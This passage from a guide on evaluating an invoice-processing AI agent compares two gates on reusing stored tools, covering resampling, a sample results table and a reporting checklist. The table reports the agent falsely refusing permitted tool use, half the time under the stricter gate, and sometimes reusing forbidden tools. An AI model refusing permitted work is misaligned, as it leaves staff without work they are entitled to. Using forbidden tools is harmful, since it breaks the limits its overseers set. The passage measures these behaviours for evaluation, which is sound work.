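The 8.5-hour difference in staff time is uncertain because it depends on how long takeovers, repairs and incidents are assumed to take. If they take 20, 10 and 30 minutes respectively, the stricter gate needs 3.7 more hours than the looser one, and the looser gate is better unless its errors do substantial further harm. If they take 10, 30 and 120 minutes, the stricter gate saves 23.2 hours. The office should therefore measure how long its clerks take on these tasks before it spends more on testing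 the gates.

Repeated runs show how much the results vary when nothing changes. Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't remove this variation. Zhang cites a study by Gonuguntla in which over 90% of supposedly identical runs diverged under one configuration. Repeated runs of the same invoice are not independent cases, and neither are the repeated workflows in *UndoBench*. Counting three runs of 1,000 invoices as 3,000 independent cases could make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

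Resampling by task avoids this mistake:

1. Draw 1,000 invoices at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. For each one drawn, include all its runs with both gates.
3. Recalculate every measure and the difference between the gates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The same draws can show how often the looser gate gives the better financial result for given values of *v*, *H* and *W*. If many invoices come from the same supplier, the office should draw suppliers instead of invoices, because one odd layout can affect all of a supplier's invoices.

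Zhang and colleagues resampled by task when they measured the effect of plans on success. Their 265 pairs of runs came from only 23 tasks. The estimated gain was 7.2 points, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4 points. They used four models, and leaving out either of two of them made the interval include zero.

### A model report

The office's report could look like this, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

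| Measure | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Useful success | 785 = 78.5% (75.8–80.9%) | 771 = 77.1% (74.4–79.6%) |
| Handed to a person | 80 = 8.0% | 118 = 11.8% |
| Failed, including crashes and timeouts | 130 = 13.0% | 111 = 11.1% |
| Could not be scored | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong reuse, where the tool doesn't fit | 45 of 300 = 15.0% (11.4–19.5%) | 6 of 300 = 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) |
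| Wrong reuse, share of all reuses | 45 of 530 = 8.5% | 6 of 306 = 2.0% |
| Unsafe reuse, where the tool is forbidden | 5 of 100 = 5.0% (2.2–11.2%) | 0 of 100 = 0% (0–3.7%) |
| False refusal, where the tool fits and is permitted | 120 of 600 = 20.0% (17.0–23.4%) | 300 of 600 = 50.0% (46.0–54.0%) |
| Compute, including building the library | $301 | $368 |
| Compute per useful success | $0.38 | $0.48 |
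| First attempt: median, mean, 95th percentile | 5, 31 and 60 seconds | 60, 43 and 60 seconds |
| Human time | 45 hours | 36.5 hours |
| Human time per useful success | 3.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

Below the table, the office should give the severity of each unsafe event and the largest single loss. It should also state which human work the hours exclude, in this case mainly checking, routine approvals and repairs of failures other than wrong reuse. A third column of results with the library switched off would show whether either gate is worth having.

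A report should also describe the test that produced the numbers. Zhang's review ends with a ten-item checklist for evaluating tools and skills, and seven of the items apply here.

| Checklist item | What the office would write |
|---|---|
| Question and contrast | Which gate to use, with the same agent, library and invoices. |
| Target population | The dates and suppliers the 1,000 invoices came from, and the split of 600, 300 and 100. |
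| Unit, coupling and runs | The unit is one invoice. Each gate ran once on each invoice, in separate runs, so variation between runs is unknown. |
| Trigger rate | The agent called a stored tool on 53.0% and 30.6% of invoices. Success is also given separately for invoices with and without a call. |
| Gains and regressions | How many invoices succeeded with only the looser gate, and how many with only the stricter one. |
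| Budget | Compute, staff time and delay for each gate. The office set no common cap, so it makes no claim about equal budgets. |
| Library and preparation | Twelve tools, their versions, every human edit, and a building cost of $60 spread over 1,000 invoices. |

The other three items don't apply to the office. One applies to studies that replay old logs, but the office ran both gates. Another applies to tests of tool search, but the office gave the agent one candidate tool per invoice. The last is to state the assumptions behind any causal claim about a group that formed during the run, and the office makes no such claim.
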